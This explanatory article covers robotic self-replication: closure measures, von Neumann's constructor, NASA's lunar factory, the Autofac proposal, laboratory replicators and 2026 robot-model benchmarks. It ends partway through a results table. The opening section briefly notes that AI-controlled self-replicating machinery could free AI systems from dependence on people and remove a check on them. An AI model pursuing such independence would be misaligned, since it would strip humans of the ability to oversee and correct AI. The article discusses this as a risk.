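# Evidence and Milestones on the Way to Self-Replicating Robots

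## What robotic self-replication means and how it is measured

In robotics, a self-replicating system is a set of robots, machines and infrastructure that can make a working copy of the whole set from raw materials without human labour. Nobody has built one. Engineers have built small devices that assemble copies of themselves from prepared parts, and some factories use robots to help build robots, so people use the phrase "self-replicating robot" for very different things.

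*Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of a history of the subject, traces the idea of machines that reproduce to the late 1600s, when philosophers were arguing over René Descartes' view that animals are machines. Opponents tried to refute this view by arguing that it implied machines could breed, which they considered absurd. The chapter defines a self-reproducing machine as a machine or manufacturing plant that collects and processes its raw materials and makes a copy of itself "within a defined range of environments". The definition mentions environments because reproduction always depends on both a structure and a suitable environment, in animals such as rabbits as well as in machines.

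Forecasters care about self-replication because human labour now limits how fast industry can grow. A factory can make more machines, but they stand idle unless people run, supply and repair them, and the number of people grows slowly. If machines did all of that work too, they could build more machines, which could build still more, and labour would no longer limit growth, though land, energy and minerals still would. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how this loop would follow from fully automated physical labour in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they label a rough research note. Another concern is that self-replicating machinery under AI control could free AI systems from their dependence on people, who now build and repair the chips, power stations and cooling plants they run on. That would remove a practical check on AI systems.

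### Four things people mean by it

The smallest physical achievement called self-replication is a robot assembling a copy of itself from finished modules that already contain motors, electronics and connectors. The robot has to find the modules, carry them and join them in the right order. The engineering can be elegant, but most of the difficulty is in making the modules, which an ordinary factory does.

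Another case is a factory that assembles robots from bought parts. Robots may do much of the assembly, but the motors, bearings, castings and chips come from suppliers whose own machines were made elsewhere. If a company announces that its robots now build robots, it can mean at most that they do this kind of assembly, unless the company also makes the parts.

An industrial system that makes robots from raw materials is much larger. It includes mines, refineries, chip plants, machine tools, power supply, transport and repair, and each must be able to produce its share of the next set. Only such a system meets the definition above.

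The remaining use of the term is for software. Researchers who test whether an AI model can "self-replicate" are usually checking whether it can copy its own files to another computer and start running there. This is a separate subject from robots that build robots, because the program runs on hardware that people have already made.

In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar argue that individual robots probably won't be able to copy themselves the way they do in science fiction. More plausibly, machines across many factories would produce parts for machines that produce parts for other machines, and only the whole collection could copy itself. Existing industry already works this way. For example, no machine in a chip plant can build a chip plant. Many of the machines might look like people at first, since engineers designed most existing equipment for human workers, but Davidson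 and Hadshar expect large efficiency gains later from dropping that constraint.

So whether a robot can build itself is a poor test, because a robot that only hauls ore could be a full member of a self-replicating system. A robot that builds a copy of itself from a kit may have little to do with such a system.

### Von Neumann's constructor

An old intuition holds that machines cannot replicate, even in principle. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. A machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it and the apparatus to carry out that description, so each generation should be simpler than the last. The problem seems worse for a machine that builds a copy of itself, since it would need a description of itself, which would include a description of that description, and so on without end.

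The mathematician John von Neumann answered both objections in 1948, in a lecture titled *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. His design has four components:

1. A constructor, A. Given a description of any machine, it gathers parts and builds that machine.
2. A copier, B. Given a description, it produces a second, identical description. It does not interpret what it copies.
3. A controller, C, which sets A and B to work in the right order.
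4. The description itself, which von Neumann called an instruction and later writers call a tape.

Write D for the three machines together (A + B + C), and I(D) for an instruction that describes D. Insert I(D) into D and start it. The controller first has the constructor read I(D) and build a new D. It then has the copier duplicate I(D), places the duplicate in the new machine, and cuts the new machine loose. One cycle gives

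D + I(D) → [D + I(D)] + [D + I(D)]

I(D) describes only D and not itself, so the regress never starts. The copier gives the offspring its instruction by copying the marks on the tape without interpreting them. *From Idea to Reality*, a later chapter of the same history, identifies this double use of the tape, carried out once and copied once, as the fundamental feature of the design. Von Neumann compared the instruction to a gene five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA.

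Replacing I(D) with an instruction for D plus another machine, F, makes the scheme useful to industry, because each cycle then produces an F as well as a copy of the system. A random change in the part of the instruction that describes F changes the product without stopping replication, while a change in the part that describes D usually leaves the next generation unable to reproduce.

Von Neumann thought the intuition that complexity must fall was correct for simple machines. In the 1949 lectures that Arthur Burks later edited in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, he proposed that a machine with fewer than some threshold number of parts can make only simpler machines, while one above the threshold can make its equal or something more complex. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but admitted he had no good estimate.

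The constructor in this scheme is universal, meaning it can build any machine that the available parts allow. Replication doesn't require a universal constructor. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) cites later and much simpler designs such as Langton's loops, which are patterns on a computer's grid of cells that copy themselves without necessarily containing one. A robot industry would likewise need to build only the parts on its own list, though that list would be very long.

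Von Neumann's argument assumes that the machine floats among an unlimited supply of ready-made parts. One version had eight kinds of parts: four that handle signals, a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts, an organ that welds and an organ that cuts. He left fuel and energy for later. He acknowledged to his audience that he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half. He also warned that choosing parts that are too large and too capable makes the problem trivial by definition.

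A NASA study, *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), describes a long row of industrial robots, all but one of which lack only a fuse. The working robot takes a fuse from a passing conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts up. There are now two working robots, so in some sense the first has reproduced. At the other extreme, the study describes a hypothetical machine that could copy itself out of a plasma of loose atoms. It treats replication as a continuum between the two, according to how disordered a starting material the system can use, and suggests the length of the shortest program that can do the job as a measure.

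Humans fall somewhere in the middle. By the study's figures, a random 100 kg collection of atoms would take about 10²⁸ bits to describe, while human chromosomes carry about 10¹⁰ bits. A rich and orderly environment makes up the difference. Relying on its surroundings is therefore not a flaw in a robot system, but a report that a robot has replicated is nearly useless without a description of what it started from.

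### Closure

Engineers measure self-replication by closure, the share of what a copy needs that the system supplies itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) starts with parts closure, which a factory has if it can make every component of every machine in it. Matter closure, or materials closure, is the ability to obtain and process all the substances in those parts. Energy closure is the ability to generate enough power, in the right forms, for construction. Information closure is the ability to direct every step. A fully closed system can still take in ore and sunlight from its surroundings, as long as it handles them without outside help.

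Any part the system cannot make is an imported part. Some writers call these parts vitamins, because humans can reproduce but must eat vitamin C, which most other vertebrates make themselves.

Freitas and Merkle credit the NASA work with three tests of a self-replicating system: whether it can make every part, whether it can make enough of each, and whether it can make them fast enough. A factory that makes ten bearings a day passes the first test for bearings, but if a copy of the factory needs ten thousand, making enough for one copy takes almost three years. Adding a machine to make a missing part can also create new gaps, because that machine has parts of its own, which may need further machines to make them.

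If a system makes a share c of a copy's mass, called its closure, each tonne of copy needs 1 − c tonnes of imports, so one tonne of imports supports 1/(1 − c) tonnes of copies. At 90% closure that is 10 tonnes. At 96% it is 25, a figure Freitas and Merkle quote from a proposal to make solar cells on the Moon. At 99% it is 100 tonnes. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the yield by ten, as much as going from zero to 90%. Early studies of space manufacturing estimated that factories could reach 90 to 96% closure, but those factories were not meant to copy themselves.

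Without full closure, a system also cannot grow exponentially on a fixed supply of imports. If imports arrive at a steady J tonnes a year, the system can add at most J/(1 − c) tonnes a year, however large it has become, so its growth is at best linear. Each doubling takes twice the imports of the one before. A million-tonne system at 99% closure would need 10,000 tonnes of imports for its next doubling and 20,000 for the one after, and the outside industry that makes those imports would have to grow at the same pace.

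Closure by mass is easy to measure but is a poor guide to independence. If a hypothetical 60 kg robot contains 120 g of chips, a system that makes everything except the chips has 99.8% closure by mass. One tonne of imported chips would be enough for more than 8,000 robots, but without chips the system can't make any working robots. Production is limited by the import that runs out first. If each copy needs nᵢ units of imported part i, and Sᵢ units are in store, the number of complete copies cannot exceed the smallest ratio Sᵢ/nᵢ.

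Microchips are the usual example of a vitamin, a part that a self-replicating machine has to get from outside. Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer George Friedman, who puts microelectronics at the top of everyone's list of vitamins because making a few ounces of chips takes many tons of machinery. Freitas and Merkle argue that molecular-scale machines would avoid this problem, but nobody has built any. A designer can reach a very high percentage of self-made parts by leaving out the hardest one, so a figure like 98% means little without a list of the other 2%.

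Another question is whether a self-replicating system can include human workers. Freitas and Merkle treat the factories of the United States, taken together, as proof that full materials and energy closure is possible, because those factories can produce more factories. They count an economy that makes all of its own structure as self-replicating, whether people or software control it. That usage is reasonable for deciding whether closure is physically possible, but it doesn't help with forecasting, because economies that depend on millions of human workers met that standard long ago.

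Labour closure accounts for those people. It is the share of the labour needed to make a copy, from mining through to repair, that machines do without people. Henry Ford's River Rouge complex outside Detroit shows how far it can fall below the other kinds of closure. The plant turned ore, coal, timber and rubber from Ford's own mines, forests and plantations into finished cars, and Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly 100% parts closure for automobiles. But it did not make copies of itself, and it needed a huge workforce to make the cars.

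The import formula also applies to labour. If machines do a share c of the labour, a fixed number of workers can support 1/(1 − c) times as much construction as they could unaided. The warning about chips applies too, because a small missing share can halt production. Clearing a jammed feeder may take two minutes out of a thousand hours, but if only a person can do it, the line stops until someone comes.

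### Terms for robots at work

Much of the evidence about labour closure comes from watching robots do jobs. One term used to describe this work is manipulation, which means handling physical objects, including grasping, moving and joining them. Industrial arms have done this well for decades when every object is in a known place. Loose cables, soft packaging and parts lying at odd angles in a bin are much harder to handle.

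A general-purpose robot is meant for many different tasks, including tasks its makers did not specifically build or train it for. A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person so that it can use spaces and tools made for people. People often confuse the two, although a humanoid may be able to do only one job and a general-purpose robot may move on wheels. Many recent robots of both kinds use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that converts camera images and an instruction such as "put the bracket in the tray" into movements. Developers train these models largely on recordings of robots performing tasks, often while a person controls them.

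That steering is teleoperation, the control of a robot by a person at a distance. On video, a teleoperated robot can look just like an autonomous one. For labour closure, the operator's time counts as human labour. An intervention is any human act that rescues, corrects, resets or repairs a robot during its work. The number of interventions can understate how much human labour a robot needs. If a machine runs for ten hours and needs help only twice, but someone has to stand beside it the whole time in case it does, the job has taken ten hours of a person's time.

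## Designs and laboratory machines that copy themselves

Some engineers have designed whole factories that would copy themselves starting from soil and sunlight, while others have built small machines that copy themselves from finished modules.

### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education ran a ten-week study in Santa Clara, California, on what automation could do in space. One team worked on self-replication, and *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents that team's plans for a factory on the Moon. The team argued mainly that self-replication would reduce cost and danger. A lunar factory eventually wears out or exhausts its ore, and then a human crew has to go and build another one. A factory that could build its own successor would make that trip unnecessary.

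The team worked out two versions, one of which copies itself as a complete unit. A mining and processing plant turns lunar soil into sheets, bars and ingots, and a parts plant turns those into components. The components go either to a production facility, which makes useful goods, or to a "universal constructor", which assembles another complete factory. In one plan, each factory builds three copies and then switches to making goods, so three generations give 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories.

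The other version grows outward from a 100-tonne seed. It has eight subsystems:

- a network of radio beacons for navigation
- paving robots
- mining robots
- a chemical processing sector
- a fabrication sector that makes parts
- an assembly sector
- a central computer
- a canopy of solar cells

Five paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a basalt platform 120 metres across. Other robots take a year to unpack and erect the seed on it. After that the factory is supposed to make 100 tonnes of its own components every working year, enough for one copy.

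The team chose the 100 tonnes and the one year as trial values, though people often repeat them as results. A hundred tonnes was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and it fell between earlier estimates for other designs. The team then estimated the mass of the subsystems and got totals between 63 and 146 tonnes, which it took as tentative support for the 100-tonne figure. The least certain estimate was for the fabrication sector, which makes the parts and is the machinery that self-replication depends on most. It ranged from 137 kg to 20.4 tonnes, a factor of about 150.

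The growth projections depend on these guesses. If each factory works only on its own copy, there are 512 factories after ten working years. If all the factories cooperate on each new copy, the number grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year instead of 2, reaching 12,367 factories that produce 1.2 million tonnes a year after ten working years. The team allowed two calendar years for each working year, so ten working years would take twenty calendar years. If a copy took ten working years instead of one, the same growth would take ten times as long.

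### What the closure analysis covered

The team did check one aspect of the design against data, which was whether lunar soil contains the right elements. For each element n it calculated an extraction ratio,

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

where Oₙ is the element's share of the finished factory, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 93%. The result is the number of kilograms of soil the plant must process for each kilogram of factory. Copper, for example, makes up about 14 parts per million of the soil. If a factory were 0.1% copper by mass, it would need about 75 kg of soil per kilogram just to get the copper. The plant can extract several elements from the same soil in turn, so the worst ratio sets the total.

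The lunar design uses only 18 elements and can get all its materials from 45 kg of soil per kilogram of factory. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kg. In both cases, 14 kg or less supplies more than 90% of the materials, and nearly all the extra digging is for the last few per cent. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95% and import the rest from Earth.

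This calculation covers only elements, and a factory with plenty of aluminium still needs a way to make bearings. For parts, the team used a much weaker argument from Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro. They argued that all existing machines are made from a finite number of kinds of part, that a finite number of operations can make those parts, and that a finite number of machines can carry out those operations. Therefore, some finite set of machines can make every machine in the set. This seems right, but all of world industry is also a finite set of machines. The argument gives no reason to think that the set fits into 100 tonnes, and Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledged that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

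### The proposed order of demonstrations

The most useful part of the study today is probably its plan for testing the idea on Earth, in four phases:

- **Phase A.** A robot arm builds a duplicate of itself from supplied parts and subassemblies, copies its own program into the duplicate and switches it on. The duplicate must then build another duplicate. The team called this last step the fertility test, because it shows that the parent has passed on the ability to replicate as well as its shape.
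- **Phase B.** With more kinds of parts, the robot also builds useful products.
- **Phase C.** People now supply only industrial feedstock such as ingots, bars and sheets. The system has to make every part itself, including the parts of the machines that make the parts.
- **Phase D.** People supply only ores and soil, and the system has to produce its own feedstock and process chemicals.

The team expected Phase C to be much harder than the two phases before it, because the list of parts stops growing only if making each part requires, on average, less than one new part.

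The phases make it easy to classify any claim about a self-replicating machine. In a shorter account of the growing factory, Freitas and Zachary (1981) considered a design credible if about two decades of dedicated research could conceivably produce its technology. More than four decades later, nobody has reported a system that completes Phase C.

### Lunar designs that start with imports

An alternative is to start with a system that can't replicate, then improve it as it grows. In 2013, Philip Metzger and colleagues worked out such a plan in *Bootstrapping Space Industry*. The first machines on the Moon would be crude, people on Earth would operate them, and rockets would bring whatever the machines couldn't make. Each generation would make a larger share of the next one and need less human control. The team estimated that about 12 tonnes of landed equipment could start a self-sustaining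 industry in around twenty years.

This plan could keep imports from doubling every time the industry does. The imported tonnage stays the same if the imported share halves with each doubling, as it does when closure rises from 90% to 95%. But each halving requires the industry to make harder parts than the last one did. Metzger and colleagues thought most of the necessary progress had to come in robotics and 3D printing, so the plan assumes advances in the same abilities that a demonstration would need to prove.

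*Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, a 2024 conference abstract, combines this approach with the NASA scheme. A 10-tonne seed lands and grows to 100 tonnes before it makes its first copy. This cuts the launch mass by a factor of ten, but a much smaller set of machines has to be able to make all the others.

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, set a strict requirement of nearly 100% closure, including tools, in *Are self replicating machines feasible*. His later paper, *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (2020), identifies the electric motor as the critical component. Lathes, printers, drills and robot arms are largely frames that hold motors. If a machine could print motors from basic materials, it would have the moving parts for most other machines.

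He treats this as a hypothesis. *Self Replicating Machines on the Moon* proposes that printing in plastic, metal, glass and ceramic together could serve as a universal construction method. Ellery's group has been testing part of this by printing motors with materials that could plausibly come from lunar soil. He proposes magnetic-core memory, an old technology that stores each bit in a small magnetised ring, partly because one memory could copy its data to another by induction. Computers built this way would be far bulkier and slower than ones with modern chips, but a small factory might be able to make them.

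### The Autofac

The engineer Carl Feynman proposed a much smaller design, the Autofac, in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024). It would be a metal shed one metre across, weighing about 50 kg. Inside would be a two-armed robot 30 cm tall and a miniature machine shop, including a mill, a lathe, a grinder, a small oven and tools for winding motors and making ball bearings. An AI model in a data centre would control it. A person would supply a 60 kg package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and the Autofac would use them to build a second Autofac in about a month.

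Feynman's estimate of the copying time begins with a human machinist. He took the price of the tools in a machine shop, subtracted the cost of the steel, and treated the rest as labour. On this basis a machinist would need about a year to build another machine shop, and a professional machinist he asked agreed. He then made three adjustments for the Autofac:

1. Its tools are one fifth the normal size and move at normal speed, so each operation takes a fifth of the time.
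2. It never sleeps or rests, which cuts the time by a further factor of four.
3. It is clumsier than a person, which doubles the time.

One year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. A thousand Autofacs would exist after a year and a billion after three. (Feynman suggested putting them on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, which has iron ore, constant wind and few neighbours.)

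The factor of two for clumsiness is the weakest number here because it isn't based on any measurement. If the robot were ten times slower than a machinist at the same scale, copying would take six months, and three years of growth would give 64 Autofacs. The labour estimate may also be too low. Makers of machine tools use large specialised equipment that a small shop lacks, and Feynman acknowledged that he might have overlooked some of it.

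Imports are another problem. By weight, an Autofac is 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including all the electronics. Feynman eventually wants the Autofacs to make their own steel and electricity, so that people would supply only a "starter pack" of about a kilogram for each copy. A billion starter packs would still contain a million tonnes of chips, wire, abrasives and so on. A commenter objected that weight is the wrong measure, because most of the effort of making an Autofac goes into the starter pack. Measured by sale value or by the number of workers needed to make each part, the imported share would be much larger.

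The most informative objection came from a commenter who had worked at a company that spent over a decade trying to fully automate its machining. Its machining cells often ran for six hours or more without help, but an operator still had to change the cutting tools once or twice a shift and spend 30 to 60 minutes getting the dimensions right again. Some jobs produced tangles of metal chips that someone had to clear every 15 minutes. Feynman replied that the Autofacs would share what they learned, so people would have to solve each problem only once or a few times. This works only if the number of new problems per machine falls faster than the number of machines rises, which he called "a hope and only a hope".

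### Machines that people have built

The first physical replicators appeared in the 1950s and were very simple. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, made wooden blocks of two shapes, A and B. *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) describes how they worked. The blocks sit in a narrow channel, too low for them to climb over one another. Shaking the channel makes loose blocks collide, but they never link. If someone first adds a linked pair, it tilts the blocks that bump into it, and they hook together in the same order. An A-B pair produces more A-B pairs, and a B-A pair produces more B-A pairs. The original pair therefore determines the form of its copies, although all the energy comes from the person shaking the channel. Penrose later built chains of four units that copied themselves and then separated.

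At about the same time, Homer Jacobson, a chemist in New York, built a replicator from a model railway. Its "organism" was a train of two cars on a siding. The front car carried instructions, and the rear car could detect passing cars and work the points. Together they picked out one car of each type from the traffic on the main loop and diverted them onto the next siding, where they formed an identical train. Each front car already contained the instructions, so the parent did not need to copy them. Jacobson planned a version that would copy them, but found it too complex to build.

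At Johns Hopkins University in 2002 and 2003, Jackrit Suthakorn, Andrew Cushing and Gregory Chirikjian built a mobile robot that assembled complete copies of itself from four subsystems: a controller, a left tread, a right tread, and a unit with the gripper and sensors. The robot followed painted lines on a surface two metres by three, where a silver spot marked the assembly point. It fetched each subsystem in turn and pushed it against the controller, where magnets and shaped blocks guided it into place. Assembly took 135 seconds, and the copy switched itself on 20 seconds later. Suthakorn reported more than 20 trials, with slight errors in a few when someone had placed a part badly.

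As Freitas and Merkle note, this robot passed NASA's fertility test because its copies could make copies. But it didn't do everything in Phase A, which also requires the parent to copy its program into the offspring. None of the 24 steps in Suthakorn's procedure does this, so the replacement controllers had to come with their programs already installed.

Victor Zykov, Efstathios Mytilinaios, Bryant Adams and Hod Lipson at Cornell University used identical cubes instead, in *Self-reproducing machines* (2005). Each cube was 10 cm across and was cut diagonally into two halves that could swivel against each other. Electromagnets on the faces let cubes grip and release one another. A tower of four cubes bent over, put down its top cube as the base of a new tower, and collected more cubes from fixed feeding points. A tower can't reach over another tower of its own height, so the unfinished copy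 helped to complete itself. The process took about two and a half minutes. People refilled the feeding points, the base plate supplied power, and every cube already contained the program.

Other groups tried to make the starting conditions harder. In *Self-replication from random parts* (2005), Saul Griffith, Dan Goldwater and Joseph Jacobson used electronic tiles drifting randomly on a cushion of air. A string of five tiles caught passing tiles of the right type and built a matching string. Nobody had to put the parts in known places, but every tile had its own electronics and latches. Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins went on to build a robot that assembled seven subsystems in 2007, and later one that used simpler components.

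RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath, prints some of its own parts. In 2008 a RepRap printed the plastic parts for another, people assembled it, and within minutes the new machine printed a part for a third. The early design could print about half of its parts by number, not counting nuts, bolts and other fasteners. People bought the rest, including the motors, electronics and metal rods. *RepRap – the replicating rapid prototyper* (Jones et al., 2011) estimated that there were about 4,500 machines after two and a half years. If that growth started from a single printer, the number doubled about every eleven weeks. But this rate mostly reflects the enthusiasm of the people who bought the parts and assembled and repaired the printers.

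More recent work has gone back to modules. In *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (2022), Amira Abdel-Rahman and colleagues at MIT designed robots made of voxels, the same lattice blocks that the robots build with. The blocks carry power and data as well as loads, so a robot could in principle use them to extend a structure, build another robot or build a larger one. Software calculates which of these would finish the job soonest. The team demonstrated parts of this process in hardware but only simulated the growth of a whole swarm. Neil Gershenfeld, who leads the laboratory, said at the time that a fully autonomous version was years away.

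In *Robot metabolism* (2025), Philippe Wyder and colleagues at Columbia University built robots from bars that lengthen and shorten and have magnets at their ends. Bars on the floor joined into flat shapes and then folded into a tetrahedron. One tetrahedron picked up a spare bar, used it like a walking stick, and moved downhill more than 66% faster. A robot also helped other bars form a tetrahedron. The experiments showed growth and assisted assembly, but not a repeated cycle of copying. They are relevant to replication because a robot improved itself with material it found, although that material was a finished actuator with its own battery and radio.

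| Machine | What it copied | Parts it started from | Surroundings | Time per copy | Generations | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose's blocks, 1957 | A linked pair | Two shapes of wooden block | Narrow channel | Depends on the shaking | Continues while loose blocks last | Blocks, channel, shaking |
| Jacobson's trains, 1958 | A two-car train | Finished cars with instructions inside | Track with sidings | Depends on passing traffic | One copy from each seed | Cars, track, power |
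| Johns Hopkins robot, 2002–2003 | The whole robot | Four subsystems | Painted lines and marked spots | 135 seconds | At least two | Subsystems in place, programs |
| Cornell cubes, 2005 | A four-cube tower | Identical cubes with motors and computers | Powered plate with feeding points | About 2.5 minutes | One shown | Cubes, refills, power, programs |
| RepRap, 2008 | About half its parts, without fasteners | Plastic filament and bought parts | Workshop or home | Days, with hand assembly | Many | Motors, electronics, rods, all assembly |
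| MIT voxel robots, 2022 | Robots, mostly in simulation | Lattice blocks and joints | Lattice of the same blocks | No full copy in hardware | None in hardware | Blocks, joints, electronics |
| Columbia bars, 2025 | No full copying cycle; growth and assisted assembly | Motorised magnetic bars | Laboratory floor and ramp | Not applicable | None | Bars, batteries, control |

Neither the speed of copying nor the number of copies is a good guide to how close a machine is to replicating from raw materials. The machine in the table that copies itself fastest dates from the early 2000s, and the one with the most copies can't assemble anything.

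### The triviality problem

Copying is easy when the parts or the surroundings already contain most of what the copy needs. The NASA team's robot that needs only a fuse is an extreme case, but the laboratory machines have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Jacobson pointed out that living things build complex structures out of simple parts, while models like his are "simple assemblies of complex parts".

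The complexity can lie in several places. In Penrose's blocks it is in the carved shapes and the walls of the channel, and in the Johns Hopkins robot it is in the controller, the painted lines and the careful placing of parts. It can also lie in living tissue. Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported in 2021 that small clumps of frog cells could push loose cells into piles, some of which developed into new swimming clumps. The parent clumps did little more than gather the cells, which are very complex and developed on their own once they were in a pile.

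Modular robots can look more general than they are because, as Freitas and Merkle note, in most designs a group of modules can rearrange or copy its pattern but can't manufacture another module. They also describe a research plan from the engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel that addresses this problem by starting with a few complex parts in an orderly environment, where copying is easy. After each success, the experimenters double the number of parts, halve the complexity of each one, and make the environment less orderly.

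Counting how many times the number of parts doubles gives a rough measure of progress. Going from four parts to a million, the scale at which von Neumann guessed that machines could make their equals, takes 18 doublings. Johns Hopkins robots went from four subsystems to seven in about four years, which is less than one doubling. The comparison is crude, because simpler parts might be easier to standardise and later doublings could go faster. Still, assembling seven modules is very far from assembling a machine from its basic components.

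### Adams and Lipson's measure

Adams and Lipson, two of the builders of the Cornell cubes, proposed a way to quantify self-replication in *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* (2009). They argued that being a self-replicator is a matter of degree, and that it depends on the object and its environment together. Their question is how much the presence of an object now changes the chance of finding objects like it later. For one kind of object and one moment in time, a simplified version is

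S = log₁₀ (P₁ / P₀)

P₁ is the probability that a new copy exists at that time if a replicator was there at the start, and P₀ is the probability if there was not. A score of zero means the replicator made no difference. A score of 3 means a copy was a thousand times more likely with the replicator, and a negative score means a copy was less likely with it.

For Penrose's blocks, P₁ is close to 1 in a well-stocked channel with enough shaking. If the blocks never link without a seed, P₀ is zero and the score is infinite. In a real channel, loose blocks would presumably link by accident occasionally. If they formed a pair in one run out of 10,000, the score would be 4. On an open table, the same seed would score about zero, because the blocks would no longer meet at the right angle and the seed would have almost no effect.

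The Johns Hopkins robot also scores extremely well on its prepared floor, because copies appeared reliably when the robot was there and four subsystems lying on the floor will essentially never join up on their own. But nearly all of its apparent ability depends on the person who laid out the parts. If the four subsystems were scattered at random over the six square metres, and the robot succeeded only when each one landed within 5 cm of its mark (a tolerance made up for illustration), each part would have about one chance in 760 of landing well enough. All four would do so about once in 340 billion attempts, even ignoring which way they face. If P₀ stayed the same, the robot's score would fall by more than 11.

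The measure is good at showing whether the replicator causes the copies or they would have appeared anyway, and how quickly its effect disappears when the environment changes. But a single score doesn't solve the triviality problem. The robot that plugs in a fuse would get an excellent score, because its neighbours never start without it. Both of these machines would score zero on a pile of steel bars and copper wire, so an experimenter would have to repeat the test with simpler parts and messier surroundings to learn how much a replicator contributes.

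### Motors, chips and machine tools

The machines built so far show that a physical machine can assemble another of its own kind, and that the copy can do the same. Researchers had mostly solved this part of the problem by 2003, with equipment on the scale of a student project. More demonstrations of the same type would add little, even if the robots were larger or looked more human.

All of these machines that move under their own power use motors or other actuators made by ordinary industry. A typical motor needs fine insulated wire, shaped iron, magnets and bearings that run true, and each of these takes its own machines to make. RepRap can print many of its own brackets and gears, but motors are harder, and Ellery's printed motors address that next step. A strong result would be a printer that makes working motors, drives itself with them, and then prints equally good motors for its successor.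 Quality matters because small errors can accumulate. A slightly loose bearing can lead to a slightly worse lathe, which then makes a worse bearing.

Machines are further from making their own computer chips. The NASA team allotted about three tonnes of its 100-tonne seed to equipment for making electronics. A single lithography machine of the kind that prints the finest patterns on today's advanced chips weighs more than 100 tonnes, and a chip plant needs many other machines. A small replicator therefore has to import its chips, as the Autofac does, or use much cruder computing, as Ellery proposes.

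## Tests of general-purpose robots

The laboratory replicators worked with easily joined parts on prepared surfaces. To replace human labour in mines, workshops and factories, robots would have to handle objects and jobs that nobody had prepared for them. Tests of general-purpose robots give some idea of how close they are to doing this. In 2026, robots running models from two leading developers, Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind, usually succeeded at tasks they had trained on and did worse at new ones. They still failed more often than not at most tasks that require dexterity.

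### How a robot model learns to move

To build a vision-language-action model, developers usually start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the internet. That model can recognise a mug or a fridge door but has never controlled a robot, so they then train it on recordings of robots at work. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes this process in detail for a model that Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, released in April 2026.

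In a typical recording, a person steers the robot through a task while a computer stores the camera images, the positions of the joints and the robot's movements. Training adjusts the model π so that, averaged over all the recordings, this quantity is as large as possible:

log π(A | O, C)

A is the short sequence of movements the robot made next, O is what its cameras and joint sensors had just recorded, and C is the context, such as the instruction "fold the shirt". The model scores well if it gives a high probability to the movements the operator chose, so it learns to imitate the operator.

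Imitation works poorly when the recordings disagree. If half the operators reach around a mug to the left and half to the right, a model that averages the two will drive the hand into the mug. The model also copies any mistakes in the recordings. Physical Intelligence therefore labels each attempt with how long it took, how good it was on a scale of one to five, and where the robot went wrong. π0.7 can then learn from clumsy and failed attempts without imitating them. When the robot works, its instructions specify quality five, no mistakes and a fast time.

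A model trained only to imitate also gets little practice at recovering from its own errors. Reinforcement learning provides some by having the robot attempt the task itself and making the actions that worked more likely. Physical Intelligence published a method for doing this on real tasks in November 2025 and used it to train specialist models, each for a single task such as making espresso. π0.7 gets much of the benefit indirectly, because its training data include records of the specialists' practice.

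Once the model is trained, controlling a robot is a loop:

1. The model receives images from up to four cameras, a few seconds of earlier images, and the positions of the robot's joints.
2. A second model turns a broad instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into the next step, such as "open the fridge door". A third can generate a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later.
3. The part of π0.7 that produces movement starts from random numbers and refines them, in five passes, into a sequence of 50 small movements. On most of the robots this is one second of motion.
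4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of these movements, and the model plans again from new images.

Planning a sequence takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds on one data-centre chip. The model has about five billion parameters, which is small for a modern AI model. A much larger one would struggle to plan fast enough to control a moving robot.

### Results on familiar tasks

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks that appeared in its training, according to Ai and colleagues. These tasks include folding laundry, building a cardboard box and making a double espresso, which requires the robot to tamp the coffee, lock the coffee holder into the machine and move the full cup aside. Earlier models usually needed separate tuning for each task to do this well. π0.7 did about as well as the company's models tuned for single tasks, and it was faster at building boxes and folding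 button-up shirts.

For many other tasks, the paper reports "task progress", a score that gives points for each step. In the zucchini test, the robot gets one point for picking up the knife, one for cutting the zucchini into thin, even slices, and one for putting the knife back safely. A robot that picked up the knife and put it back safely without cutting anything would score 67%. Progress scores are fine for comparing two models, but they can make a robot look more useful than it is.

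Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which controls a humanoid's legs as well as its upper body, in July 2026. DeepMind's earlier models controlled only the upper body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid called Apollo 2 walking to a table, picking up a watering can, carrying it to some shelves and putting it in a bin on the bottom shelf. DeepMind also published a chart of success rates for eleven tasks. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) lists all the figures from the chart, and those given in Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* match them.

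| Robot and hand | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 humanoid, using its whole body | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
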